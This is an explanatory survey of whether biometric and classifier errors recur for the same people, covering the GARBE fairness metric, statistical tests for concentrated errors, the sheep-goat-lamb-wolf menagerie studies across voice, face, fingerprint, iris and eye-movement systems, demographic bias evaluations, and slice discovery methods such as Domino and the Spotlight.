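Researchers who study fairness use the Gini coefficient to compare demographic groups. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, proposed the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability, or GARBE:

GARBE = *α* × *G*(false match rates) + (1 − *α*) × *G*(false non-match rates)

Each *G* compares the average error rates of the groups, and *α* sets how much false matches count. Since there are usually only a few groups, the formula multiplies each coefficient by *n*/(*n* − 1) so that it can reach 1.

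Howard and colleagues tested GARBE on 126 face recognition algorithms, using NIST's error rates for eight demographic groups. With *α* at 0.5, it ranged from 0.165 to 0.618. They wanted to avoid the drawbacks of two earlier measures. One used the largest difference between any two groups, but false match rates are so small that their differences hardly affected the result until *α* exceeded 0.99. The other used ratios, so it had no upper limit and could not be calculated when a group had no errors.

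The result depends on how the analyst defines the groups. In an example from Howard and colleagues, three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, and the corrected coefficient is 0.25. Merging the first two groups gives 10 and 10, and the coefficient drops to 0. They therefore ask researchers to report the grouping and the group sizes. They also point out that an algorithm that rejects everybody is perfectly fair by this measure, so a buyer has to weigh fairness against accuracy. In their data, the algorithm with the lowest overall false non-match rate, about 0.22%, had a GARBE of 0.54, while another had a higher rate, 0.38%, but a lower GARBE, 0.37.

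Researchers have since applied GARBE to other biometrics, including voices in *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024). Its official status is less clear. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) cites the standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 for its use of the Gini coefficient over groups. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), however, the standard calls for differences and ratios between groups but does not prescribe a single fairness score.

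Even a GARBE of 0 does not rule out systematic errors, because each group's rate is still an average over its members.

### Telling repetition from luck

To find out whether errors really recur for the same people, an analyst has to work out what chance would produce and compare it with the data. Suppose 200 users make 50 attempts each to unlock their phones, and the phones wrongly reject 400 of the 10,000 attempts, an average FRR of 4%. If all users had the same true rate and their attempts were independent, the number of rejections per user would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 2. The probability of exactly *k* rejections would be

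C(50, *k*) × 0.04ᵏ × 0.96⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of 50. Adding up these probabilities gives a baseline:

| Rejections out of 50 | Probability for one user | Expected number among 200 users |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 1.4% | 2.9 |
| 7 or more | 0.36% | 0.72 |
| 8 or more | 0.078% | 0.16 |
| 9 or more | 0.015% | 0.03 |
| 10 or more | 0.0025% | 0.005 |

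Chance alone would produce about three users with six rejections each, which is three times the average error rate, though a manager who saw their complaints would probably suspect a fault. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for even one user with ten rejections.

The last column matters because the analyst picked the worst of 200 people. Similarly, at an average FAR of 10%, a given attacker-victim pair has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing five false accepts in five checks. But 317 users form 100,172 such pairs, so a test of that size should contain about one such run even if every pair has the same 10% FAR.

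The usual safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. For a 5% risk over 200 users, a user's result must have a probability below 0.025%, which requires nine or more rejections. This strict threshold may miss users with a real but moderate problem. An analyst who will accept a few false alarms may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits their expected share among the flagged users. At a limit of 5%, it would flag everyone with eight or more rejections, provided that at least four users had that many.

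#### Testing all users together

Before trying to identify the users who are rejected unusually often, an analyst can also test whether users differ at all. In the example, chance alone gives the number of rejections per user a variance of 50 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 1.92. If the observed variance is clearly larger, the counts are overdispersed. The test statistic is the sum of (*x* − 2)²/1.92 over all users, where *x* is a user's number of rejections. By chance alone, it should be about 200, give or take 22. If the variance were three times the expected value, the statistic would be about 600.

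Such a result shows that the true rates vary, but not how they vary. A single user whom the phone rejects 50 times out of 50 adds 1,200 to the sum, so the analyst should always look at the individual counts as well.

The beta-binomial model describes the variation. It assumes that each user's true error rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that the user's errors then follow a binomial distribution with that rate. It plays the same role for trials that Mohler and colleagues' model plays for crimes, except that a user cannot have more errors than trials. The variance of the counts is

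*nm*(1 − *m*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

where *r* is again the correlation between two trials on the same user. If the observed variance is three times the chance value, 1 + 49*r* equals 3 and *r* is about 0.041. The true rates then have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points around their mean of 4%.

The model can be used to correct the Gini coefficient for chance variation. With these numbers, the raw coefficient of the observed rates would be about 0.60, while that of the true rates would be about 0.50. If all users had the same true rate, the raw coefficient would still be about 0.38. Subtracting 0.38 from 0.60 gives 0.22, which is far too low, because chance variation and variation in true rates do not add up in a Gini coefficient as they do in a variance.

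The model also gives a better estimate of each user's error rate. Someone with nine rejections out of 50 has an observed FRR of 18%, but part of that is probably bad luck. The model adds 23.5 hypothetical attempts at the average error rate to each user's record, so this user's estimate becomes (9 + 0.94)/(50 + 23.5), or 13.5%. This works badly if the true rates don't form a smooth curve, for example if the phone always rejects two users and treats the other 198 alike. A mixture of two fixed rates would then fit better.

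#### When the trials are not alike

The binomial baseline assumes that all attempts are independent and equally difficult, but real tests often violate both assumptions. Eberz's eye-tracking system, for instance, bases each decision on a sliding window of recent samples, so consecutive decisions share almost all their data. A thousand decisions may amount to only a few independent trials, and counting each decision as a separate trial would make the errors for almost any user look systematic.

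Permutation tests deal with some of these difficulties. The analyst shuffles the users' names over the recorded results, recalculates the measure of concentration, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. This gives the range of values to expect if errors have no connection to users. If 20 of the 10,000 shuffled values are at least as high as the real value, a result that high would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. The method works for the maximum, the variance or the Gini coefficient, and it needs no formula for the value expected by chance.

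The analyst must decide what to shuffle. If some attempts took place in the dark and others in daylight, the analyst should shuffle names only among attempts made in the same light. Otherwise, users who made more attempts in the dark would look like systematic failures. If each user took part in several sessions, the analyst should move whole sessions together to preserve the dependence between attempts in the same session. For false accepts, the analyst can shuffle the attackers' error rates within each victim's row of the confusion matrix and see how much the attackers' averages vary. Easy victims stay easy in every shuffle, so if the averages vary much more in the real data than in the shuffles, some attackers must do well against many victims.

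No reanalysis of a single session can show that an error will persist. A user may have sat badly in front of the camera that afternoon, and all 50 attempts would share the problem. In Eberz's eye-tracking data, false rejects were concentrated on a few users within one session and more evenly spread over two weeks. The analyst therefore needs trials from another day. If users' true rates are stable, their error counts on two days should have a correlation of

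*nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

which is 0.68 in the example with 50 trials a day. A perfect correlation would be too much to expect, because luck affects both days. But a correlation near 0 would mean that the concentration came from the conditions of a single day.

New data also solve the problem of having picked the worst users. Suppose five users had nine or more rejections, and each makes another 50 attempts. With five comparisons, the Bonferroni limit is 1% per user, and seven rejections are enough to confirm a problem. Users with nine rejections in the first round can expect only about 6.8 in the second, even if nothing about them or the phone has changed. Anyone who installed a software update between the rounds might wrongly credit it with the improvement.

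#### How many trials are enough

The number of trials needed depends above all on how bad the bad units are. The following figures assume 200 users, an average error rate of 4%, independent trials and a Bonferroni limit of 5%, with at least an 80% chance of flagging a user who has the stated rate:

| True error rate of the user | Trials needed per user |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 20% | about 60 |
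| 10% | about 300 |
| 8% | about 600 |

A small test can find a user whom a system always gets wrong, but it takes hundreds of trials to prove that a particular user has twice the average error rate. Both tasks need more trials when consecutive trials resemble each other, and when errors are measured for attacker-victim pairs, because there are more comparisons.

Fewer trials per user are enough if the analyst only wants to know whether errors are concentrated. With two attempts each from 20,000 users and an average error rate of 4%, chance would produce 32 users with two errors. With *r* at 0.041, as in the example above, there would be about 63. The difference is far too large to be chance, but about half of those 63 users would have had two errors even without any concentration, and the data don't show which half.

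## Do real systems keep misclassifying the same people?

Real systems usually keep misclassifying the same people as long as the algorithm and the recordings stay the same. Tests of voices, faces, gait and eye movements have found that errors or poor scores recur for particular people. It is much less certain that the same people would have trouble with another algorithm or on another day, and for fingerprints and irises there is good evidence that many would not.

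### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Speech researchers have long called speakers "sheep" if a system handles them well and "goats" if it handles them badly. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, added two more categories of speaker and tested statistically whether any of the four exist. They studied speaker verification, where a system decides whether a recording comes from a particular person.

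Each trial compares a recording by speaker *j* with the model, or template, of speaker *k* and produces a score. Doddington and colleagues wrote down a null hypothesis for each kind of problem speaker:

| Animal | Description | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Goat | The system often rejects this speaker's own recordings | When *j* and *k* are the same person, scores have the same distribution for everyone |
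| Lamb | The system easily accepts other people as this speaker | When *j* and *k* differ, the distribution does not depend on whose model it is (*k*) |
| Wolf | The system easily accepts this speaker as other people | When *j* and *k* differ, the distribution does not depend on who is speaking (*j*) |

All other speakers are called sheep. A wolf does not have to be a skilled mimic. The recordings were ordinary telephone speech, and nobody was trying to sound like anyone else.

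The recordings came from NIST's 1998 evaluation of speaker recognition, which had 500 speakers and 12 competing systems. Many things besides a voice can change a score, so Doddington and colleagues used only female speakers, models trained on two sessions, and 30-second test recordings made from a different phone number than the training recordings, with the same type of microphone throughout. This left 535 genuine trials from 154 speakers. The official evaluation had compared each recording with only ten models, which was too few to look for lambs and wolves. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore ran its system again on every combination, which produced 399,462 impostor trials. The main results all come from this system.

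Doddington and colleagues used three tests. The F-test compares the variation in average scores between speakers with the variation within each speaker's scores. The Kruskal–Wallis test does something similar with ranks instead of scores, so it does not assume that scores are normally distributed. The Durbin test is useful for lambs and wolves. To find lambs, it ranks the models separately for each person speaking and then adds up each model's ranks. A wolf who scores highly against every model therefore cannot make some models look weaker than others.

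The tests rejected all three null hypotheses at the 1% significance level. Lambs were slightly more likely than other speakers to also be wolves, with a correlation of about 0.26. Goats were not especially likely to be lambs or wolves.

Doddington and colleagues then counted errors at a threshold where the system missed 1% of genuine speakers and accepted 10% of impostors. The 25% most goat-like speakers caused 75% of the misses. This is weak evidence that misses are concentrated in a few speakers, because it rests on a handful of errors. The ranking covered only the 39 women with at least five test recordings, so the top quarter is about ten people. One percent of 535 trials is about five misses, and these women made only some of the trials, so 75% of the misses may be just three or four recordings.

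The ranking also came from the same scores as the misses. A miss is a very low score, and a very low score makes a speaker rank as more goat-like, so the most goat-like speakers would have had most of the misses even if luck alone had decided who scored low. The statistical tests are better evidence because they check whether speakers differ by more than luck would explain. However, they show that *scores* depend on the speaker, not that misses do, since a speaker with below-average scores may still be comfortably above the threshold.

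Doddington and colleagues thought it quite unlikely that speakers fall into separate classes, and expected a continuum on which people are more or less goatish, lambish or wolfish. In their plot of lambs, one model gave an impostor a very high score, but no separate group stood out. They also warned that the differences may not come from the voices at all. A system may recognise someone poorly because she usually calls from a bad phone, and restricting the microphone type removes only part of this problem.

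*Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie* applied the same idea to face images from a widely used research collection. It also found statistical evidence of goats, lambs and wolves, though that evidence is limited to the one collection.

### Touch, gait and eye movements

Five of Eberz's 16 datasets illustrate how much error distributions differ between behavioural biometrics:

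| Dataset | Users | EER | Gini coefficient of false accepts | Highest FAR of any pair | Pairs always accepted | Users never rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, separate sessions | 41 | 3.0% | 0.75 | 40% | 0% | 5% |
| Gait I | 14 | 8.4% | 0.87 | 96% | 0% | 57% |
| Gait II | 24 | 28.4% | 0.59 | 100% | 12% | 33% |
| Eye movements, one session | 30 | 6.9% | 0.92 | 100% | 2% | 93% |
| Eye movements, reading only | 10 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 21% | 0% | 70% |

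Of the accurate systems, the one using touch input spreads its errors most evenly across people. If the checks are independent, even the most successful impostor would have only a 1% chance of passing five in a row. The system also falsely rejected about 39 of the 41 users at least once.

The eye-tracking data from a single session are close to the opposite extreme. The system never rejected 28 of the 30 users. Its average false reject rate (FRR) was about 7%, or roughly two in 30, so it must have rejected the other two users almost every time. If poor calibration is the reason, an operator could fairly easily recalibrate the tracker for those two. In Gait I, the mean and standard deviation of the FRR are similarly consistent with the system rejecting a single walker nearly every time.

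The false accepts in the same eye-tracking session are harder to fix. In about 17 of the 870 attacker-victim pairs, the attacker passed every check. No impostor in the reading dataset passed more than 21% of the checks, yet that dataset has an even higher Gini coefficient, 0.95, partly because false accepts are so rare in it. The pairs that always passed are therefore better evidence than the coefficients for Eberz's conclusion that eye movements are especially prone to systematic errors.

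Gait II looks worst, with about 66 pairs that always passed. But "always" here means for about 22 seconds of walking, because the recordings averaged only 44 seconds per person and half of each was used for training. Participants mostly walked slowly in the training half and faster in the test half, and Eberz gives this change in speed as a possible reason for the high EER.

The thesis gives a Gini coefficient of 0.87 for Gait II's false rejects, which must be a mistake. It also gives a mean error rate of 34%, at which the coefficient cannot exceed 0.66. Gait I has the same coefficient, so the value for Gait II may be a copying error.

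Eberz's results don't show whether these systems have wolves or lambs. A pair can pass every check because the attacker does well against many victims (a wolf), because the victim is easy for many attackers (a lamb), or because these two people happen to resemble each other. Doddington and colleagues tested for wolves and lambs separately, but a Gini coefficient over pairs doesn't distinguish these three reasons. An operator can protect a lamb by giving her a stricter threshold, but if 17 unrelated pairs of people resemble each other, there may be no single user who stands out.

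### Can a distinctive feature make a system less secure?

Eberz's eye-tracking system uses pupil size, the timing of eye movements and their position on the screen. Pupil diameter is one of the features that best separate users. But Eberz argues that it also adds systematic errors, because a person's pupil size is fairly stable, so the system keeps confusing people whose pupils are about the same size. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* warns more generally that a distinctive feature can lower the average error and still make a system less secure.

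The evidence is a comparison of the system with and without pupil diameter. In the single-session data, removing it lowered the Gini coefficient of false accepts from 0.92 to 0.77, and the kurtosis fell as well. Eberz takes both changes as signs of fewer systematic errors. But the EER nearly tripled, and this alone would have lowered both measures:

| | With pupil diameter | Without pupil diameter |
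|---|---|---|
| EER | 6.9% | 19.8% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Highest possible Gini coefficient | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Kurtosis | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| Kurtosis if every pair either always or never passed | 12.6 | 3.3 |
| Correlation between two checks of the same pair | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Pairs always accepted | 2% | 9% |

If the mean false accept rate (FAR) is close to the EER, as the calculated rows assume, the Gini coefficient is near its maximum in both versions, and the kurtosis is near the value for a system in which every pair either always or never passes. The correlation between two checks of the same pair does not have a falling maximum, and it rises only slightly without pupil diameter, from 0.60 to 0.63 in the data from separate sessions and from 0.52 to 0.58 over two weeks. The errors are about as concentrated as before, but there are many more of them, and the number of pairs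 that always pass grows from about 17 to about 78.

Another table in Eberz's thesis shows a similar pattern for a different classifier, which learns only from the owner's data, at a setting where the system never rejects a genuine user. In a single session recorded at 500 measurements per second, removing pupil diameter raised the EER only from 1.0% to 1.3%, but it raised the share of attackers whom the system never detected from 15% to 52%. This share rose by at least 24 percentage points in all twelve combinations of dataset and recording speed that Eberz tested.

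These results support the general warning that a change can lower the average error while making a system less secure, but they do not support the claim about pupil diameter. Here, the harmful change was removing the feature. In five of the twelve combinations, the EER fell when Eberz removed pupil diameter. Over two weeks at the highest recording speed, for example, it fell from 3.9% to 3.7%, while the share of undetected attackers rose from 3% to 32%.

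Part of the rise in undetected attackers may come from a few unusual genuine samples that forced the threshold down, so a different threshold might give a smaller difference.

The mechanism that Eberz proposes is still possible. A classifier that relies too heavily on one stable feature may ignore other differences between two people who share that feature. To test this, a researcher would need to find pairs that pass every check when the classifier uses pupil diameter but not when it doesn't, and confirm that the two people in each pair have similar pupils. Comparing the two versions at the same average FAR would also keep the change in the average from affecting the result. Eberz's summary statistics are not enough for this test, because the pairs that always pass with pupil diameter may be a subset of those that always pass without it, or entirely different pairs.

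### Does a goat stay a goat?

Teli, Beveridge and colleagues (2011) ask in *Biometric zoos* whether someone who is a goat (hard to recognise) for algorithm A on dataset X is also a goat for algorithm B on dataset Y. To find out whether the person is hard to recognise, an analyst needs new recordings of them as well as a second algorithm, because if two algorithms fail on the same blurred photograph, the photograph may be the problem.

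#### Fingerprints

The clearest evidence comes from fingerprints. In the early 2000s, US government reports stated that about 2% of people could not provide usable prints. Hicklin, Watson and Ulery (2005), in *The Myth of Goats*, traced this figure mostly to a database of prints that immigration officers had taken under difficult conditions, largely from manual labourers. About 2% of the *prints* were too poor to match, and later reports misreported this as 2% of *people*. An earlier NIST study had taken 30 sets of prints from each of 100 people and found two people whose ridges had worn away. With such a small sample, the true share could have been between almost zero and 4.7%.

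Hicklin and colleagues used fingerprints from US border checks to select 6,000 people who had each given prints of both index fingers at least ten times within six months. They compared every print with the same person's other prints of that finger (ten prints make 45 pairs), using two of the more accurate matching programs available. They called a comparison hard if its score was no better than the threshold at which 1% of impostors would pass.

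None of the 6,000 people had a finger that was hard to match every time. At most two people had a finger that was hard to match in more than half of its comparisons, and at most 0.32% had one that was hard to match in at least a quarter. About 6% had at least one hard comparison. A single bad print is used in nine of a finger's 45 comparisons, or 20%, so most of these people probably had just one bad print.

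Left index fingers were hard to match about 0.7% of the time overall, but 13% of the time when the right index finger was hard to match on the same occasion. This suggests that something about the visit affected both hands, such as the officer, the scanner or the condition of the person's skin that day, although a lasting skin problem could also do so.

Some people did give poor prints repeatedly. On a separate measure of image quality, about 0.1% of people had ten poor prints out of ten for a given finger, which would almost never happen if poor prints were spread randomly across people. But the matching programs could still recognise most of these people, so repeatedly poor input does not always lead to repeated errors.

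Hicklin and colleagues also point out that the 1998 study defined goats as people who are difficult to recognise, but tested whether some people are *more* difficult than others. The difference hardly matters for a system that works poorly for many speakers. For an accurate fingerprint system, however, an F-test on scores would show that some people are harder to match than almost everyone else, even if those people pass every time.

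The study has limits too. People who cross the US border ten times in six months are mostly flight crews and business travellers, who rarely wear down their fingertips at work. Hicklin and colleagues expect more goats among manual labourers and older people, and when the matching program is less accurate.

#### Irises and the extended menagerie

In 2010, Neil Yager and Ted Dunstone extended the menagerie by looking at two things together: how well users match themselves and how well they match other people. This gave them four new animals:

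- Doves match themselves well and others badly, which is ideal.
- Chameleons match both themselves and others well, so they cause false accepts.
- Phantoms match both badly, so they cause false rejects.
- Worms match themselves badly and others well, so they cause both kinds of error.

The definitions depend on a user's rank. A worm, for example, is in the lowest quarter of users for matching himself and the highest quarter for matching others. If the two rankings were unrelated, about one user in 16 would be a worm in any system, however accurate it was. Yager and Dunstone therefore test whether an animal is more or less common than one in 16. But a user can be given one of these labels without suffering any errors, which is the same problem Hicklin and colleagues found in the definition of goats.

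Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc (2012), in *The Biometric Menagerie*, reject both Doddington's animals and the extended menagerie, at least for irises. They ran 12 tests on one collection of iris images, varying the size of the code that represents an iris, how that code is computed and the decision rule. They found that a user's category depended on these settings as well as on the user.

Part of this is unavoidable. A system that refuses to decide whenever a score lies between the lowest genuine score and the highest impostor score makes no errors, so all its users are sheep. When Popescu-Bodorin and colleagues gradually narrowed this range, wolves, lambs and goats began to appear. This is a good reason to report the threshold along with the names of the problem users, but it does not show that the errors are random. At any fixed threshold, some users may still fail much more often than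 chance would explain.

Their objection to wolves and lambs is stronger. If comparing A with B gives the same score as comparing B with A, whenever A passes as B, B also passes as A, so calling one the wolf and the other the lamb is arbitrary. This applies to many iris systems, where both sides of a comparison are the same kind of code, but not to the 1998 voice system, which compared a short recording with a model built from two sessions. In that system, the correlation between being a wolf and being a lamb was only 0.26, so the two were clearly different.

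Popescu-Bodorin and colleagues also compare false accepts to a lottery, in which a drawn number partly matches many tickets without being special. They believe that iris codes match each other by chance in the same way, and that the remedy is a system that distinguishes codes better. This is plausible for irises. *Searching for Doppelgangers* describes the codes of any two different irises as a fairly constant distance apart, whereas unrelated people can have faces that are very easy to confuse. If all impostor comparisons have nearly the same chance of passing, few people can be lambs or wolves. But whether they do has to be measured, and the result for irises may not hold for faces or voices.

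In *On the consistency of the biometric menagerie for irises and iris matchers*, Paone and Flynn (2011) tested whether people stay in the same category. They ran three recognition algorithms on the same iris images and also classified left and right eyes separately. One third of the people were weak users for only one of the three algorithms. A quarter had one weak iris whose category did not match the other eye's. Paone and Flynn conclude that the categories are only useful if an operator always uses the same algorithm and treats the two eyes separately.

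The one third is close to what unrelated labels would produce. If each algorithm called 20% of people weak at random, 38% would be weak for exactly one algorithm and about 10% for two or more. It is more informative to compare the share of people who are actually weak for two or more algorithms with that 10%. Paone and Flynn considered none of the potentially weak users reliably weak, because their labels differed between algorithms or between eyes.

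#### Faces and voices

In face recognition, photographic conditions can change a person's category. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) examined four face recognition systems and found that pose, blur and noise affect the scores a person gets when compared with strangers. It also cites earlier work in which a person's zoo category changed easily with the lighting. Someone classed as a lamb in blurred photographs may therefore be an ordinary user in sharp ones.

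This also makes agreement between algorithms difficult to interpret. In the fingerprint study, 0.6% of comparisons were hard for one matching program, 0.7% for the other and 0.4% for both. If the programs' difficulties had been unrelated, only about 0.004% would have been hard for both, so the overlap was about a hundred times what chance would explain. Hardly anyone in the study was consistently hard to match, so most of the overlap must come from the individual prints.

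Voices may be more stable than irises, but the recent evidence is mixed. In *Exploring individual speaker behaviour within a forensic automatic speaker recognition system*, Hughes, Xu and colleagues (2024) varied which speech sounds the recordings contained. Including vowels generally improved recognition, but some speakers' results were about the same whichever sounds were included, so the system's performance on these speakers does not seem to depend much on what they say.

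Harrington, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems*, ran old and new systems on the same forensic recordings. Results improved through the first three generations, both overall and for individual speakers, but not with the fourth. The individual results matter here because developers mostly adopt a new approach when its overall score on a common dataset improves. An operator who replaces a system should therefore test the known problem users again and look for new ones.

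### Individuals and demographic groups

Public debate about recurring errors in face analysis has mostly been about groups. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The programs did not identify anyone, and the tested versions are long out of date, but the study made it standard for such evaluations to report error rates for combinations of skin type and gender.

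In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. These rates tended to be high for people from Africa and East Asia and low for people from Eastern Europe. However, several algorithms from Chinese developors had low false match rates for East Asian faces, so the worst-affected group can change with the algorithm, just as an individual's category can. NIST still publishes results by demographic group as developers submit new algorithms.

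In 2025, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that British police use to search for a face among photographs in a national database. If the person isn't in the database, the software should return nobody. At one setting, it returned at least one wrong candidate in 0.04% of such searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

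The figure of 5.5% describes neither Black men nor Black women well. Dividing the group by sex reveals a difference of a factor of about 25, and dividing it further by age might reveal more. But even very small groups can hide differences between individuals. The variation in error rates between people has two parts:

variance between people = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

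On the phones with an average FRR of 4%, users' true rates had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, which is a variance of 16. If half of the users belonged to a group with an average of 2% and half to a group with an average of 6%, the threefold difference would rightly cause concern. But each group's average would be only 2 points from the overall mean, so the variance between groups would be 4. The remaining three quarters of the variance would be between people in the same group.

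The 1998 voice study is a real example of variation within a group. All the speakers in its analysis were women using the same type of microphone, but scores still differed significantly between speakers. Comparing men with women could not have identified these goats.

In an extreme case, problem users are spread evenly across demographic groups, and comparing the groups does not reveal them. If a phone always rejects five people in each of eight groups of 1,000 and never rejects anyone else, every group has an FRR of 0.5%. The comparison finds no difference, although 40 people can never unlock their phones. Dividing the groups by further characteristics will not help if the 40 people share none of those characteristics. Finding these people would require data on repeated attempts by the same person.

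The opposite mistake is also possible, because a few individuals can raise a whole group's error rate. In a group of 50 people, one person whom the system always rejects adds two percentage points to the group's FRR. Doddington and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of randomly selected groups of speakers from NIST's 1997 data. At the same miss rate, the groups' false alarm rates differed by a factor of up to nine, although the groups had no demographic meaning.

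Before attributing a difference to age, sex or ethnicity, an analyst should therefore run a permutation test, this time shuffling group labels among people, to see how often random groups differ by as much. Chance is an unlikely explanation for large, consistent differences like those in NIST's tests. But if a company tests its system on 20 people from each group, a single goat or pair of lookalikes could produce most of the difference.

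## How are failing groups found when no one has labelled them?

The measures described so far need a record of which person or group each trial belongs to, and many datasets lack one. A hospital might have 10,000 chest X-rays, with the correct diagnosis and a classifier's output for each, but no list of the properties that make an X-ray hard to classify. The analyst first has to find the failing group, which is usually defined by the kind of input rather than by the person.

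For example, some classifiers that look for collapsed lungs rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. As Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Domino*, these classifiers often make mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. "Collapsed lung without a drain" is a slice, a subset of inputs that share a describable property and on which the classifier does worse. With a margin *ε* that the analyst chooses, the condition is

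accuracy with the property < accuracy without the property − *ε*

Slice discovery is the automatic search for such subsets when nobody has labelled the property. It can only find groups whose members have something in common. If a phone always rejects 40 people who share no describable characteristic, they do not form a slice.

### From recorded attributes to clusters

The search is simplest when each case has recorded attributes, such as age, nationality or type of scanner. Programs such as Slice Finder and SliceLine use these attributes and the classifier's errors to find conditions under which the classifier does badly, for instance "nationality = Peruvian". The results are easy to read, but the number of possible conditions grows quickly. With 100 yes/no attributes, about 1.3 million conditions combine up to three of them. Many will have a high error rate by chance, so the analyst has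 to correct for the number of comparisons. The search also cannot find a property that nobody recorded.

Images, sound and text often come without attributes, but a neural network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. Most slice discovery methods look for groups in these embeddings. GEORGE, a method from 2020, takes the embeddings from the classifier itself, compresses them to a few dimensions and clusters each class separately. GEORGE then trains a new classifier to do well on every cluster. An analyst who only wants to find errors can rank the clusters by how badly the original classifier does on them.

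Domino, the method from the paper of the same name, also uses the true and predicted classes to form the groups. It fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. For an input with embedding *z*, true class *y* and predicted class *ŷ*, the model computes

*L*(*z*, *y*, *ŷ*) = Σⱼ *πⱼ* × *N*(*z*; *μⱼ*, *Cⱼ*) × [*Pⱼ*(*y*) × *Qⱼ*(*ŷ*)]^*γ*

Here *πⱼ* is group *j*'s share of the data, and *N* is a normal distribution with centre *μⱼ* and spread *Cⱼ*. *Pⱼ* and *Qⱼ* give the shares of each true and each predicted class in the group. The program chooses all these values to maximise the product of *L* over the whole dataset. The exponent *γ* sets how much the classes count compared with the embedding.

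Suppose two photographs have the same embedding and neither shows a bird, but the classifier reports a bird in one of them. Two groups of equal size have the same centre and spread and contain only photographs without birds. The classifier reports a bird in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. With Domino's *γ* at 0, each photograph is equally likely to belong to either group. With *γ* at 1, the misclassified photograph belongs to the first group with 90% probability, and with *γ* at 2, about 99%. The correctly classified photograph belongs to the second group with the same probabilities. Domino can therefore separate errors from correct cases with the same embedding, which helps it find errors but can make a group look worse than it is.

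Domino takes its embeddings from a network such as CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions and places both in the same space. The shared space also lets Domino describe a group by searching a list of phrases for one whose embedding fits the group better than it fits the class as a whole.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, a simpler method. It compresses a classifier's embeddings to two dimensions and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third. It then clusters the points and ranks each cluster by its error rate multiplied by its number of errors.

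### Searching for the worst region

Clustering divides up the whole dataset, although the analyst may only care about the parts where the classifier fails. D'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for those parts directly. Each input *i* has an embedding *xᵢ* and a loss *ℓᵢ*, a number that is high when the classifier is confidently wrong. A spotlight with centre *μ* and precision *τ* gives each input the weight

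*kᵢ* = max(1 − *τ*‖*xᵢ* − *μ*‖², 0)

An input at the centre has a weight of 1, and inputs far away have a weight of 0. The program moves the spotlight and changes its width to maximise the weighted average loss,

Σ*kᵢℓᵢ* / Σ*kᵢ*, subject to Σ*kᵢ* ≥ *S*

Without the minimum size *S*, the best spotlight would cover only the single worst input. D'Eon and colleagues set *S* to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. To find more regions, the program lowers the losses of inputs it has already covered and searches again.

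They tried this on a classifier that labels product reviews as positive or negative and was trained only on English sentences. The first spotlight found reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently called negative. Sorting the reviews by loss would not have revealed this, because almost all the reviews with the highest loss were mislabelled, such as one whose writer said that one star was too high but gave at least four. On a set of faces, separate spotlights found side views, young children and faces in shadow. A comparison by age could also have found the children, but the dataset had no labels for side views or shadows.

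### Starting from a description

The methods above find a group first, and someone then has to work out what its members share. Newer methods often reverse the order. HiBug2 and LADDER use language models to suggest attributes, then search for those, alone or in combination, that are associated with poor performance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GH-ESD* that lists of attributes do not capture relations well. For example, the attributes "bicycle" and "occluded" do not show that a person is partly hiding the bicycle.

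Their method works on object detectors, programs that mark the objects in a picture, and it treats each object or wrongly marked region as a case. It has three steps:

1. A language model lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". It proposes more conditions after reading automatically generated captions of regions from the dataset.
2. A second model, which can process images, judges whether each region meets each condition. The program converts its preference for "yes" over "no" into a matching score between 0 and 1.
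3. The program checks whether errors become more frequent as the matching score rises, using both correct and incorrect regions with a score above 0.5.

In the third step, the program sorts the regions by score and fits a line to the errors in each of many overlapping windows. It keeps the condition if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. In one test, it kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", for which errors did not rise consistently.

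The rule has two weaknesses. Taking the steepest of many slopes can inflate the result by chance, even if the condition is unrelated to the errors. If the detector fails on every region with a score above 0.5, all the slopes are 0 and the rule rejects what may be the worst slice in the data. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which avoids the first problem but not the second. The correlation agreed with the known slices about as well as the slopes did.

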